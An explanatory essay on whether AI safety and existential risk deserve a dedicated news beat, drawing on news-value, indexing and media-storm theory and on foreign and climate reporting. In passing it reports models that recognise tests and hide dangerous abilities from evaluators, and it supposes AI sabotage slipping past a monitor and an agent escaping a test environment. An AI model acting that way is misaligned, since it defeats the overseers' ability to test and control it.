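# AI Safety and Existential Risk as a Regular News Beat

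## What a news beat is, and what an AI safety beat would cover

A news beat is a subject or institution that a particular reporter covers continuously, such as the courts, the health service or the White House. National newspapers and broadcasters have foreign policy reporters, for example, who file stories whether or not there is a war. Some journalists argue that the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), including the chance that it causes a catastrophe, now needs its own beat. Others think such a beat would give speculation or company publicity the status of news. They disagree partly about AI and partly about how having a dedicated reporter affects coverage of any subject.

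### How a newsroom divides its work

In NBCU Academy's *What Is Beat Reporting?*, Joy Wang, an editorial director at NBC News, compares a beat reporter to a police officer with a territory. When something happens there, the editor knows whom to send, because that reporter already has the background knowledge and contacts. Beats can be places like the Midwest, institutions like a government department or Facebook, or topics like health or weather. Covering OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an institutional beat, while covering AI safety wherever it comes up, in companies, universities and parliaments, is a topic beat.

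Reporters without a beat work on general assignment and may cover a trial one day and a film festival the next. They learn fast, and newsrooms need them. But Zamith notes in *Types of Journalism* that they are more likely to get facts wrong, especially on unfamiliar subjects, and may have few sources to call.

A desk is a group of reporters who cover a subject area under one editor. A newspaper's home, business and foreign pages each have one. CorpComms Magazine's *The role of news desks* (2012) describes desk editors as the first level of management, under pressure from both their reporters and the section heads above them. The News Manual's *Journalism & Media Glossary* defines a bureau as an office away from the main newsroom, often overseas.

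Editors also look for a news peg, a recent event that gives them a reason to run a story today. The peg can be a vote, a verdict, a new report or an anniversary. Stories without a peg, which journalists call evergreen, would be just as good next week, so editors often hold them.

A newsroom's beats determine which subjects get steady attention and which get it only when something goes wrong. Reich, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing News Beat Structures across 13 Countries*, mapped the beats at 13 leading dailies, including The Guardian, Le Monde and The Washington Post. They interviewed news executives in 2023 and checked the answers against staff lists, bylines and online profiles. Topic specialists made up 62% of the journalists. Foreign reporters were 14%, politics reporters 12.5%, climate and environment reporters 3.2% and technology reporters 2.0%. AI had no category of its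 own. The five smallest newsrooms together had one technology reporter among 250 journalists (0.4%). These are elite papers, which have always specialised more than television or the popular press. The count dates from within a year of ChatGPT's release, so it shows where newsrooms started.

### Four tests for a standing beat

A newsroom can publish many stories about AI risk without having a beat on it. A standing beat has an assigned reporter, an editor and a budget, produces stories between major events, and gets a new reporter when the current one leaves. An outsider can check much of this from bylines, staff pages and job advertisements.

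A beat needs a named reporter. A newspaper's technology correspondent who also covers phones, social media and antitrust cases gets to AI safety only when there is time.

A beat needs an editor who is responsible for the subject and has a budget for it. The editor has to approve three weeks of reading court filings, a lawyer's review of the draft, or a trip to a research conference, and has to argue for the story when space is short. A reporter on a temporary outside grant may have the beat title without any of this support.

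The newsroom has to replace a reporter who leaves. Much older beats have failed this test. The journalism institute Poynter reported in 2011 that newspapers had dropped or merged beats as basic as courts and municipal government, and cited a media strategist's estimate that only one in ten television stations assigned reporters to formal beats. If newspapers can drop courts, a beat that exists because one reporter cares about it will probably end when that reporter takes another job. This is also the slowest test to apply, because nobody can know the result until the first reporter on the beat leaves.

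A beat also has to produce stories between major events. NewsLab's advice to television stations quotes a news director who warned that without beats, reporters live on "a diet of breaking news, planned events and newspaper stories". For AI safety, the test is what a newsroom publishes in a month without a big model release, hearing or open letter. Stories in such a month come mostly from enterprise reporting, in which the reporter finds the idea, requests the records and builds the sources without a press release to start from.

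All four tests measure whether coverage lasts, not whether it is any good, so a beat could pass them even if its reporters wrote credulous stories for years.

### What the beat would cover

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Misuse occurs when someone uses a model to do harm, such as writing malware or forging an intimate photograph. A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report classes this as a kind of malfunction. It also has a category for systemic risks, such as disruption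 of the labour market, which most newsrooms would more naturally give to an economics reporter.

Existential risk is a narrower term than AI safety. It means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* excluded even a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover. By that standard, an AI-assisted cyberattack that closed hospitals for a month would be a grave AI safety story but not an existential risk. A reporter who confuses the two terms makes ordinary product testing sound like a matter of human survival.

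Much of what the beat would cover happens inside frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reporters would probably spend the most time on testing. Developers and outside evaluators test models before and after release to find out what they can do and how they fail. Problems with these tests are also news. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes abilities and behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

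The beat would also cover companies' safety policies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents that set out what precautions they will take if their models reach certain levels of ability. Most such commitments are voluntary. A reporter who keeps the old versions can compare them with the new ones, and compare both with what the company does.

Incidents are closest to ordinary news. Casper and Mindermann describe steep growth in the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and sexual images, and say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Reporters could therefore ask who decided against using those methods. The beat would also cover research findings, such as whether a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a publicly downloadable model still works after someone tries to train the knowledge back in. It would cover regulation too, as a few jurisdictions turn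 voluntary practices into law.

Forecasts are awkward to cover because the plausible outcomes vary so widely. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that AI progress through 2030 will slow or stall, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. Covering forecasts like this means reporting the full range rather than only the most exciting end.

### Coverage that looks similar

Business reporting on AI companies is easy to mistake for this beat because both cover the same companies. When a lab releases a model, a business reporter wants to know the price, the customers and the effect on competitors. A safety reporter wants to know what the testers found, how long they had, and whether the release followed the lab's own policy. These questions overlap when commercial pressure affects safety, such as when a lab cuts testing short because of a rival's launch date.

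An AI safety beat would cover some present harms, but which ones count can change. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in their 2025 edition, then left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. They kept scams, fraud and blackmail. Casper and Mindermann include child sexual abuse material and chatbots that affirm users' harmful beliefs among their priorities. So a story about AI-written scams belongs to the safety beat, while one about a biased hiring program probably belongs to another. A newsroom with a safety beat would still need reporters to cover harms like bias.

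Some newsroom jobs with "AI" in the title involve using AI to make or sell news. Digiday's *New AI-focused roles signal an evolution of AI strategy at news publishers* describes several from 2025: a chief AI officer at The Washington Post who leads product development, a newsroom AI editor at Reuters, and a newsroom AI lead at Business Insider. People in these jobs don't have to write about AI risk. But "AI editor" can also mean someone who edits stories about AI, so job titles don't reliably show how many people report on the subject.

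### The case for the beat

In *The media reckons with AGI*, Shakeel Hashim argues that journalists should stop dismissing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a marketing stunt, expand their coverage considerably, and examine what a world with AGI should look like. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. At the end of 2024, he wrote, many people at AI companies expected to build it within two years. He allows that they could be wrong, as earlier forecasters were. If they are right, he argues, the consequences for work, war and democracy would be enormous, and without regulation a few companies would make decisions that affect everyone. He cites climate change as a warning because he thinks newsrooms took decades to cover it properly. Hashim was working at Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds AI journalism, when he wrote the piece, so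 he had a professional interest in its conclusion.

That is an argument for importance. The argument for neglect is in an interview that Hashim gave to Filan (2025), in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*. National news desks had begun to appoint AI reporters, he said there, but most coverage still sat in technology publications, and the reporters he spoke to had far more to cover than time to cover it. He put this down mainly to the poor finances of journalism. He also saw a gap in belief: journalists would write about people who expected powerful AI soon, but as holders of a curious opinion. Filan's example was the American election of 2024. Magazines had run sympathetic profiles of people who feared AI, yet he doubted that any big column had asked which candidate would be better on AI catastrophe. (One appeared a few days after they spoke.)

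Other journalists have made similar appeals. Columbia Journalism Review cites the technology writer Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker. It contrasts them with the critic Max Read, who takes a more detached view of the predictions.

Part of the case for an AI safety beat holds even if AGI is far off. If existing methods would have prevented many recent incidents, someone should ask companies why they didn't use them, and ask again six months later. This claim is narrower than Hashim's and much easier to defend.

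### The case against it

One objection to a beat on AI catastrophe is that its reporters would use vague terms every day. Michael Davis (2026), a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that people who hype AI exploit the vagueness of terms like "intelligence" and "autonomy". Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* similarly objects that journalists use "AI" for both the general intelligence readers know from fiction and the generative tools those readers use, which at worst misinforms them.

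Critics can also point to 2023. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a TIME cover that June about the end of humanity, and many other doomsday stories around the same time. Governments proposed stringent AI laws shortly afterwards. It is reasonable to worry that frightening coverage of uncertain risks could move policy before much is known, though this sequence does not prove that the stories led to the proposals, and governments had other reasons to act.

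In *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, accuses podcasters of repeating company leaders' forecasts as fact and The New York Times of letting its AI commentary become cheerleading. Marcus thinks Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has learned that outrageous statements get press.

A permanent beat could make this worse. Magin and Maurer (2019), in *Beat Journalism and Reporting*, describe how beat reporters lose their distance from the people they cover. Reporters who grow too loyal to their sources end up being used by them, and those who turn too hostile lose their sources' trust. Some start to feel like advocates and behave like activists. Reporters on the same beat may also come to think alike. Hashim himself observes that almost everyone who engages seriously with imminent AGI works at an AI company. Reporters on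 an AI safety beat would probably rely heavily on those people as sources, so the beat looks very vulnerable to excessive loyalty.

An editor who appoints an existential risk correspondent also implies that the subject provides enough material for a full-time job, and readers may take that as an established fact.

Hashim and Marcus agree more than they seem to. Hashim calls scepticism about technologists' promises "very justified". Marcus wants journalists to do due diligence, which takes time and knowledge that general assignment reporters tend to lack. The beat's advocates and critics disagree about how years on the subject affect a specialist, who may become harder to fool or may drift towards the sources' views. Both happen on other beats. The headlines of 2023 do not settle the question, because a permanent reporter might have made them less alarming or might have kept them coming after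 the summer.

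## What theories of news predict about slow and uncertain risks

Whether a permanent reporter would have changed the headlines of 2023 depends partly on how stories get into a newspaper. Sociologists and political scientists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by watching newsrooms or counting what they publish. Few had AI in mind, but their theories make fairly definite predictions about how the news will cover a subject whose worst outcome has never happened.

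### Where newsrooms put their reporters

In *Making News by Doing Work*, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman asked how an organisation can handle unexpected events routinely. Part of her answer was that journalists sort stories by how they can schedule the work. A fire needs a reporter at once, whereas a bill on its way through a legislature lets an editor plan weeks ahead. In her 1978 book *Making News*, she called the wider arrangement a news net. Newsrooms post reporters where they expect news, such as city halls, courts and police headquarters. They catch the big stories there but tend to miss events far from any posted reporter.

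Mark Fishman's *Manufacturing the News* found that beats send reporters almost entirely to government agencies and corporate bureaucracies. A crime reporter learns about crime from the police and the courts. A review of the book on the World Socialist Party's American website (WSPUS) quotes Fishman's remark that even rocks, trees and squirrels reached the newspaper through an official agency, the Forestry Service. Beats are cheap to run because, as the review points out, police officers, city clerks and morticians have already noticed the event, interpreted it and often half written the story, and somebody else pays their wages.

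Benson (2004), in *Bringing the Sociology of Media Back In*, argues that models of this kind overemphasize small-scale influences like routines and bureaucratic pressure. Two newspapers with reporters at the same courthouse can still differ greatly because their owners, readers and competitors differ. The fieldwork is also decades old, though the basic arrangement seems to have lasted. Reich and colleagues concluded from their 13-country comparison that beat systems respond to cultural and other changes while keeping their underlying logic.

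If Fishman is right, AI safety coverage will follow the institutions that produce documents on a schedule. Labs have press offices and release dates, and parliaments have hearings, so they would get more coverage than an independent researcher with a worrying result and no press officer. For years no agency logged AI malfunctions the way a police station logs burglaries, and laws that require developers to report serious incidents are only starting to change that. Fishman's account predicts that as these laws take effect, there will be more stories about incidents even if the number of incidents stays the same.

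Reporters also learn about frontier labs from the labs' own staff, so the organisation that detects and interprets a problem is often the one that caused it. Crime reporters face this difficulty only when the police themselves are the story, because the police usually tell them about crimes committed by other people.

### What makes an event news

Editors still decide which of a beat reporter's stories to run. Scholars use the term "news values" for the properties that make editors select an event. The classic list comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* by Galtung and Ruge (1965), two researchers at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo. They compared world events to many radio stations broadcasting at once and asked which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial.

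Their first factor, frequency, is the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning, and it matters most for slow risks. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper, but building a dam takes much longer and goes unnoticed until its inauguration. Other factors include intensity, clear meaning, cultural closeness, agreement with what people expect or want, surprise, and whether the story is already running. Four more, which they thought applied especially in the "northwestern corner of the world", are elite nations, elite people, named individuals and bad consequences.

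They also explained how some of these reinforce each other. Bad news is usually quick. For example, a house that took months to build can burn down in one night. News about individuals is easy to produce because one interview can be enough, while a story about social forces needs many interviews and some data.

They proposed that the factors add up, and that an event weak on one can make up for it on another. If an event needed six of the twelve to qualify, there would be 924 possible combinations. They also proposed that journalists exaggerate whatever made a story newsworthy once they have selected it, and that everyone along the chain from reporter to reader does this again.

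Galtung and Ruge tested some of this by coding 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They expected news from culturally distant countries to concentrate on leaders, because Norwegian readers would identify less with ordinary people there. Top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of the news items on the Congo crisis and top Belgian leaders in 15%, which fits that expectation. But all three crises were dramatic, so the test reveals little about slow trends, and the cuttings don't show what the papers left out. Galtung and Ruge admitted that the proper test would be to watch journalists choose stories, and that they had no such data.

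*International News*, a later article in the same journal, argued that it may be impossible to disprove Galtung and Ruge's theory as a whole. This is a serious problem because strength on one factor can always excuse weakness on another. Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, object that Galtung and Ruge treated newsworthiness as a property of events, when journalists also create it through the words and pictures they choose.

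Galtung argued in TRANSCEND's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020) that the resulting bias had left the world unprepared for something like BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. Their rise took decades and offered few distinct events to report.

Harcup and O'Neill, two British scholars who had worked as journalists, updated the list in *What is news?* (2016). They read 711 lead stories published in ten UK newspapers in November 2014 and found bad news in 62% of them, surprise in 49% and good news in 19%. They proposed fifteen news values, adding conflict, exclusivity, striking pictures and "shareability" on social media. Like the Norwegian study, theirs did not count the stories that the newspapers rejected. Both researchers scored every story and discussed their disagreements, but they acknowledged that the scoring was subjective.

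### Three stories on the same list

Suppose three events happen in one week, all invented but of familiar types. A safety researcher resigns from a well-known frontier lab and posts a letter warning that the company is cutting corners on a technology that could kill everyone. A rival lab launches a new model with a slick video and a famous chief executive on stage. A university team reports that its monitor, a program that checks another AI system's work for signs of misbehaviour, now catches 88% of planted sabotage attempts in tests, up from 84%.

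Here is how they might score on the list from Harcup and O'Neill:

| News value | Resignation | Product launch | Monitoring result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | no | no | no |
| Bad news | yes | no | no |
| Conflict | yes | no | no |
| Surprise | yes | no | no |
| Audio-visuals | no | yes | no |
| Shareability | yes | yes | no |
| Entertainment | no | no | no |
| Drama | yes | no | no |
| Follow-up | yes | yes | no |
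| Power elite | yes | yes | no |
| Relevance | yes | yes | no |
| Magnitude | yes | yes | no |
| Celebrity | no | yes | no |
| Good news | no | yes | yes |
| News organisation's agenda | varies | varies | varies |
| **Total** | **9** | **8** | **1** |

An editor could dispute several of these scores. A launch might be surprising, and a researcher could add exclusivity by giving one newspaper the first interview. The monitoring result would still score far lower.

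The scores of nine and eight are close, but the resignation has bad news and surprise, the two values that turned up most often in the British papers. It also involves a named person who did something on a particular day. It would probably run in the general news pages, while the launch would go to the technology or business desk. The monitoring result is unlikely to appear outside a specialist newsletter, yet it is the only one of the three stories certain to include a measurement of whether people can keep AI systems under control. The launch may come with a system card, in which the developer reports test results and known risks, but a journalist would have to read the card to include them in a story.

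Galtung and Ruge's idea of compensation suggests how the monitoring story could get into the news. Suppose a reporter learned that a lab had been using such a monitor and had switched it off to save money. The story would then involve conflict, bad news and a powerful company, and it would be an exclusive. To find that out, a reporter would already have to know what the monitor is for, which is a good argument for a specialist.

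Their idea of exaggeration suggests what might go wrong. The headline "AI gets away with one sabotage attempt in eight" would be roughly correct as arithmetic but badly misleading, because the researchers planted the attempts themselves and the figure had just improved. A specialist under pressure to get on the front page might write it too.

### Whose disagreements get reported

After the researcher resigns, reporters look for people to comment. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that journalists choose voices by a rule of thumb he called indexing. They match the range of opinion in their coverage to the range among officials with the power to affect the outcome. They include outsiders whose views some of those officials are already expressing. Other outsiders tend to appear as protesters or lawbreakers,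 which does not make them look credible.

Bennett tested the idea on the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. He examined 2,148 news articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986. Of the 889 opinions in the news stories, 604 came from US officials or government bodies and only 139 from other Americans. Public opposition averaged almost 60% in the Harris poll over this period, but only five news stories mentioned polls in their headlines.

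In the spring of 1986, the White House accused vulnerable members of Congress of being soft on communism, and the opposition in the House collapsed. In the Times, congressional opposition fell from 19% of all opinion in the news to 5%. The paper's editorial pages had been critical for three years, but their opposition also fell to the bottom of its previous range, just as Congress voted on $100 million of military aid.

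This evidence is striking, but it covers only one newspaper and one policy, and Bennett himself says that it falls well short of a general theory. He also measured opposition in Congress from the Times's own reports, so part of the fall could reflect what the paper chose to report about Congress. The rule may also be specific to the United States. Sabry (2017) argues in *Unamerican Views* that it does not carry over to the rest of the world.

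Indexing predicts that coverage of catastrophic AI risk will depend more on whether politicians disagree about it than on whether the evidence has changed. The subject would fade from political coverage if the main parties agreed not to regulate the labs, however worried researchers were, or if they agreed on a strict law. Bennett expected indexing to hold best in military affairs, foreign policy, trade and economic policy, and governments increasingly discuss AI as part of those subjects.

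Reporters may also index their coverage to the views of company executives, who have more influence over AI than most legislators do. This extends the theory beyond Bennett's evidence. If it happens, the acceptable range of opinion about AI risk would run from the most anxious lab leader to the most relaxed. It would exclude people who think no lab should be building such systems and people who think the whole worry is a marketing exercise.

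### How attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first, experts are alarmed but the public isn't. Then a dramatic event suddenly alarms the public, who are also very confident that somebody can fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what they would have to give up to fix it, including arrangements that benefit them. In the fourth, they lose interest as they become discouraged or bored and another issue arrives. In the long final stage, interest occasionally revives. The problem still gets more attention than it did before its discovery, and any agencies created while interest was high usually survive.

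Downs's essay on American environmental politics did not measure news coverage, and later opinion polls qualify its argument. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* found that Americans had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted. So a fall in attention is weak evidence that people have stopped caring.

Downs did not think every problem went through the cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack excitement or lose it. AI risk fits the second condition very well, since many people find AI useful and some companies profit enormously from it. It fits the other two badly, because the subject is hardly dull and, although scams and forged images hurt a minority, a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone. Downs's theory therefore predicts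 a less complete decline for AI risk than for a problem like poor public transport. It also predicts that new AI agencies and laws would outlive the alarm that produced them, which would give the reporters Fishman describes a source of news when public attention is low.

In *Making the News*, Amber Boydstun (2013) looked for these rises and falls in a decade of New York Times front pages. A few issues got most of the front-page attention and many got none. She distinguishes between an alarm mode, in which journalists rush to a breaking story, and a patrol mode, in which they look around an area for stories, as a beat reporter does.

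The two modes can combine to produce a media storm, a sudden surge of coverage that stays high for at least a week. News organisations rushed to cover Hurricane Katrina in 2005, then kept reporters there to investigate housing and the emergency agency's failures. The investigation can also come first. Boston Globe reporters spent months investigating sexual abuse by Catholic priests before their 2002 articles set off an alarm at other news organisations.

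*When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) describes two ways media storms grow. Editors who have covered an event heavily come to see further stories about it as more newsworthy, and other outlets copy them. In *Two faces of media attention*, Boydstun and two colleagues compared American and Belgian news and found that storms followed a common pattern in both countries. Storm coverage changes less abruptly than ordinary coverage, but it is even more concentrated on a few issues.

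Coverage of police killings in the United States shows that a media storm can come and go without a similar change in the underlying problem. The New York Times published just over 100 articles a year on police use of deadly force in the decade before 2014. It published 705 in 2014, when an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, and 1,525 in 2020, when an officer killed George Floyd. Between those storms, coverage fell back to its old level, although the police still killed more than 1,000 people a year.

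UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes *Catching Fire in the News*, a 2026 book by Boydstun and three co-authors. According to the book, a media storm needs a newsworthy event, a political background that makes the event seem relevant, and enough space in the news and outside amplification to keep it going. All three are much easier to recognise afterwards, so the account would have been little help in predicting, for example, which AI warning would catch on before the surge of September 2026.

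Boydstun's distinction predicts that without a regular beat, AI safety will get bursts of alarm coverage with little in between. A beat reporter on patrol can raise the alarm or keep working after it. Of all these theories, hers most directly supports a standing beat, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarm is justified. A reporter on patrol can also keep a weak story going for weeks.

### Is the risk slow-moving?

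By 2026, AI risk only partly fit the comparison with climate change as a slow trend that daily news misses. Developers kept releasing more capable models, security incidents involving AI were frequent, and legislators were arguing over bills and passing some of them, so a daily newspaper had plenty to report. However, the catastrophe that some researchers fear had never happened. Calling AI risk "slow-moving" confuses how often something happens with whether the worst outcome has any precedent.

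Galtung and Ruge's prediction about frequency changes most, because AI safety no longer has to wait years for a reportable event, the equivalent of a dam's inauguration. But they also thought that regular, repeated events attract less attention than unexpected ones, so the tenth security incident will probably have to be worse than the ninth to get the same space. An incident also needs a clear meaning. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, one expert may see an early sign of losing control, another an ordinary software fault, and a third good publicity for the company. Editors can easily report the incident itself, but they are likely to leave out what it implies about catastrophe because that is ambiguous.

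A steady supply of events also changes the prediction from Downs's theory. New incidents can renew alarm before boredom fully sets in, so several short cycles look more likely than one long one. Frequent incidents could both help and hinder Boydstun's patrols. They make it easier to justify a full-time reporter, but a reporter with a new incident to cover every morning may never have time to patrol, and the beat could stay permanently in alarm mode.

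Indexing's predictions change less, because the theory doesn't depend on how fast the underlying problem moves. Bills and hearings give officials more to disagree about, which should widen the range of voices in the news. The news net changes only as fast as new agencies and reporting rules appear.

Human extinction has no precedent, so journalists have no footage, witnesses or inquiry findings to report. They have to rely on a forecast or a person who believes one, and the person makes a better story. This may partly explain Hashim's complaint that reporters treat the expectation of powerful AI as a curious opinion. Ozone depletion was also hard to cover while it was only a theoretical prediction, and it became news when satellite images showed it. Existential risk from AI offers no equivalent image early enough for anyone to act on it. The nearest substitutes are smaller accidents and test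 results, and the stories about test results are the ones that scored one out of fifteen.

Some of the risk also builds slowly. Companies and governments may hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, without the change happening on any particular day. A daily paper could report every AI incident of the year and still miss that monitors were catching a smaller share of them. Galtung and Ruge expected weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks to correct some of the daily press's neglect of trends, and such publications may do the same for AI.

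## How foreign, climate, nuclear and health reporting became regular beats

Newspapers have some experience covering dangers that build slowly or have never happened. The planet warmed for decades before most readers noticed, nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, and specialists warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19. Foreign policy differs because it produces news every day, but its coverage shows how a permanent beat can succeed and what happens when it loses its support.

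### Foreign policy

American newspapers printed foreign news before they had any reporters. In an interview on a Louisiana State University website, the historian John Hamilton explained that colonial readers cared about Europe and that foreign stories were less likely to get a printer in trouble with the authorities. Foreign stories were also cheap until newspapers began to pay for correspondents, housing and interpreters abroad.

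Governments made daily coverage much easier. Regular press briefings have been a Washington tradition since the 1950s, according to The Washington Times (2025). The State Department, the American foreign ministry, briefed reporters nearly every weekday in May 2016, according to Government Executive's *State Department Defends Lack of Daily Press Briefings as Temporary* (2017). Reporters could also talk to less senior officials who knew a subject in detail. The briefings gave reporters the same kind of scheduled news supply that Fishman described at police stations and courthouses.

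Most of that supply is now gone. The State Department held weekly briefings in early 2025 but had dropped them by the end of the summer. That November it held one question-and-answer press conference, while China's foreign ministry held at least 20 briefings. For *Reporters Grapple with New Rules for Covering U.S. Diplomacy*, DiDonato (2026) interviewed correspondents who now spend much of their time deciphering the president's social media posts. "Anybody can look at social media," Shaun Tandon, who covers the department for the news agency Agence France-Presse, told him. Bauder reported in *Pentagon blocks photographers from Hegseth's briefings on the Iran war* (2026) that most mainstream news organisations gave up their desks at the Pentagon rather than accept new rules.

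Christian Whiton, a former State Department adviser, defended the change, telling The Washington Times that the public gets a more concise answer when the president or a cabinet secretary speaks directly. But reporters then have nobody to ask about the details.

Tandon still has the job, though, so a large news agency evidently thinks American diplomacy is worth a full-time correspondent even without briefings. Official routines make a beat cheaper and its stories better informed, but a newsroom can keep the beat without them if its customers need the coverage enough.

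Correspondents abroad have fared worse than correspondents in Washington. In 2003 the American Journalism Review, a trade magazine, counted 307 full-time foreign correspondents at US newspapers. By 2010 there were 234, according to Kumar's *Foreign Correspondents*. The real fall was larger because the later count included contract writers. Over the same years, the number of papers and chains with a Washington reporter dedicated to foreign affairs fell from 13 to six.

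Foreign stories became scarcer as well. Kumar (2012), in *Shrinking Foreign Coverage*, reported that foreign news fell 53% over 25 years at eight dailies, two from each region of the United States. The figure is rough because AJR's researchers read only seven days' editions of each paper. According to a commentary in Phil Taylor's papers, an archive at the University of Leeds, foreign affairs made up 27% of front-page articles in 1977 and 1987, 21% in 2003 and 14% in 2004.

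Big events do not always protect a beat. *Retreating from the World* (Enda, 2011) found that 18 newspapers and two chains had closed all their foreign bureaus since 1998. All but two of them closed their last bureau after 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. American troops were fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan at the time.

Enda also reports that the Chicago Tribune once had its own correspondents in Mexico City, Moscow, Baghdad and Buenos Aires, but had none by 2010. By then its former foreign editor ran a desk that took stories from a sister paper and the news agencies, edited them, and sent finished pages to seven newspapers. Readers still got three to five foreign stories a day. An outsider counting articles might have concluded that the Tribune still had a foreign beat, which is one reason to check for a named reporter.

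The decline was not steady. The Washington Post had 20 foreign bureaus in 2003, 17 in Kumar's later count and 21 at the start of 2026. In February 2026, it dismissed about 300 journalists, a third of its newsroom. It closed nine bureaus, including those in Jerusalem and Kyiv, according to Jacobin's *Writing Puff Pieces While the World Burns* (2026). The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026) puts the remaining international staff at eight or more correspondents and some local employees. Those who left included some of the last Western reporters working in authoritarian countries, according to NPR's *These foreign correspondents covered inaccessible places then they were laid off* (2026). Matt Murray, the Post's executive editor, told staff that the paper would keep a presence in "close to a dozen locations" and concentrate there on national security,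 according to CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026).

Broadcasters have cut foreign reporting too. CBS News decided in October 2025 to close its Johannesburg bureau, as TheWrap reported in *CBS News Cuts 'Evening News,' 'Mornings' Streaming Shows in Newsroom-Wide Layoffs*. In November 2026, *CBS' Buyout Carnage* (Darcy, 2026) first reported that the network's foreign desk had lost much of its staff to buyouts. More than two dozen people left the London bureau, which runs much of the network's foreign coverage, according to *MAGA-Curious CBS Boss Hit With 'Extinction-Level' Nightmare* (Kimmins, 2026). Kimmins attributes the departures partly to anger at the foreign editor and partly to an expected merger with CNN, so they are poor evidence about demand for foreign news.

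The US government also cut its own international broadcasting. By June 2025 it had eliminated 1,400 jobs at Voice of America and its parent agency, an 85% reduction since March, according to JURIST's *Layoff notices served to hundreds of Voice of America and USAGM employees* (2025). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that a federal judge later ruled the shutdown unlawful and ordered more than 1,000 employees back to work.

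The organisations that kept their foreign staff tended to have customers who needed foreign news for their work. The Wall Street Journal had 36 foreign bureaus in 2003 and 35 in Kumar's later count. The Los Angeles Times, which served a general readership in one region, went from 24 to 13. Bloomberg, whose main customers are financial firms, had 101 foreign bureaus. NPR, the American public radio network, is an exception. It serves a general audience but grew from six foreign bureaus to 17 in a decade.

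Editors who closed bureaus often told Enda that readers could find foreign news online. They were right, and AI safety also has plenty of newsletters and podcasts. W. Joseph Campbell, a former correspondent who teaches journalism, replied that many people never look for foreign news but read a story about another country because it is in front of them. If he is right, a general newspaper adds most by reaching people who would never subscribe to a newsletter about AI risk, though they are also the least likely to pay extra for the coverage.

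### Climate change and false balance

Climate change is the nearest precedent for covering a slow risk. It became a major story in the United States in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress during a summer of heat and drought. Within two years, newspaper coverage of it showed what researchers now treat as a standard example of false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal.

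In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American dailies (The Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, The New York Times and The Washington Post) for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and sampled 636, of which 340 discussed whether human activity was warming the planet.

Of the 340 articles, 53% balanced two views about evenly, one that people were partly causing the warming and the other that natural variation alone could account for it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubts about the human role, and about 6% presented only the case for it. The researchers measured scientific opinion mainly by the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses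 climate research.

Climate coverage in 1988 and 1989 mostly followed the scientists. It shifted to balancing opposing views in 1990, as the subject became more political. At about this time, government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted sources, and a small group of sceptics began to appear regularly in the news. Reporters widened the range of opinion in their stories when politicians began to disagree, much as Bennett's indexing rule would predict.

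Some companies and lobby groups tried to exploit the habit. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry opponents of climate action proposed to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. The plan had a media budget of $600,000, and one of its proposed measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles about how to respond to climate change, found that 78% balanced cautious and urgent courses of action, and treated this as a failure too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that there was false balance in coverage of the science but objects that the study confuses this with balance in coverage of policy. The objection seems right. Physicists can find out why the planet is warming, but whether emissions cuts should be mandatory depends partly on costs and on what people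 value, so a reporter who covers that question as a debate is describing it accurately.

Some even-handed articles from the early 1990s may also have been closer to the science of their day than the coding suggests. The IPCC did not report a "discernible" human influence on the climate until its second assessment, completed in 1995.

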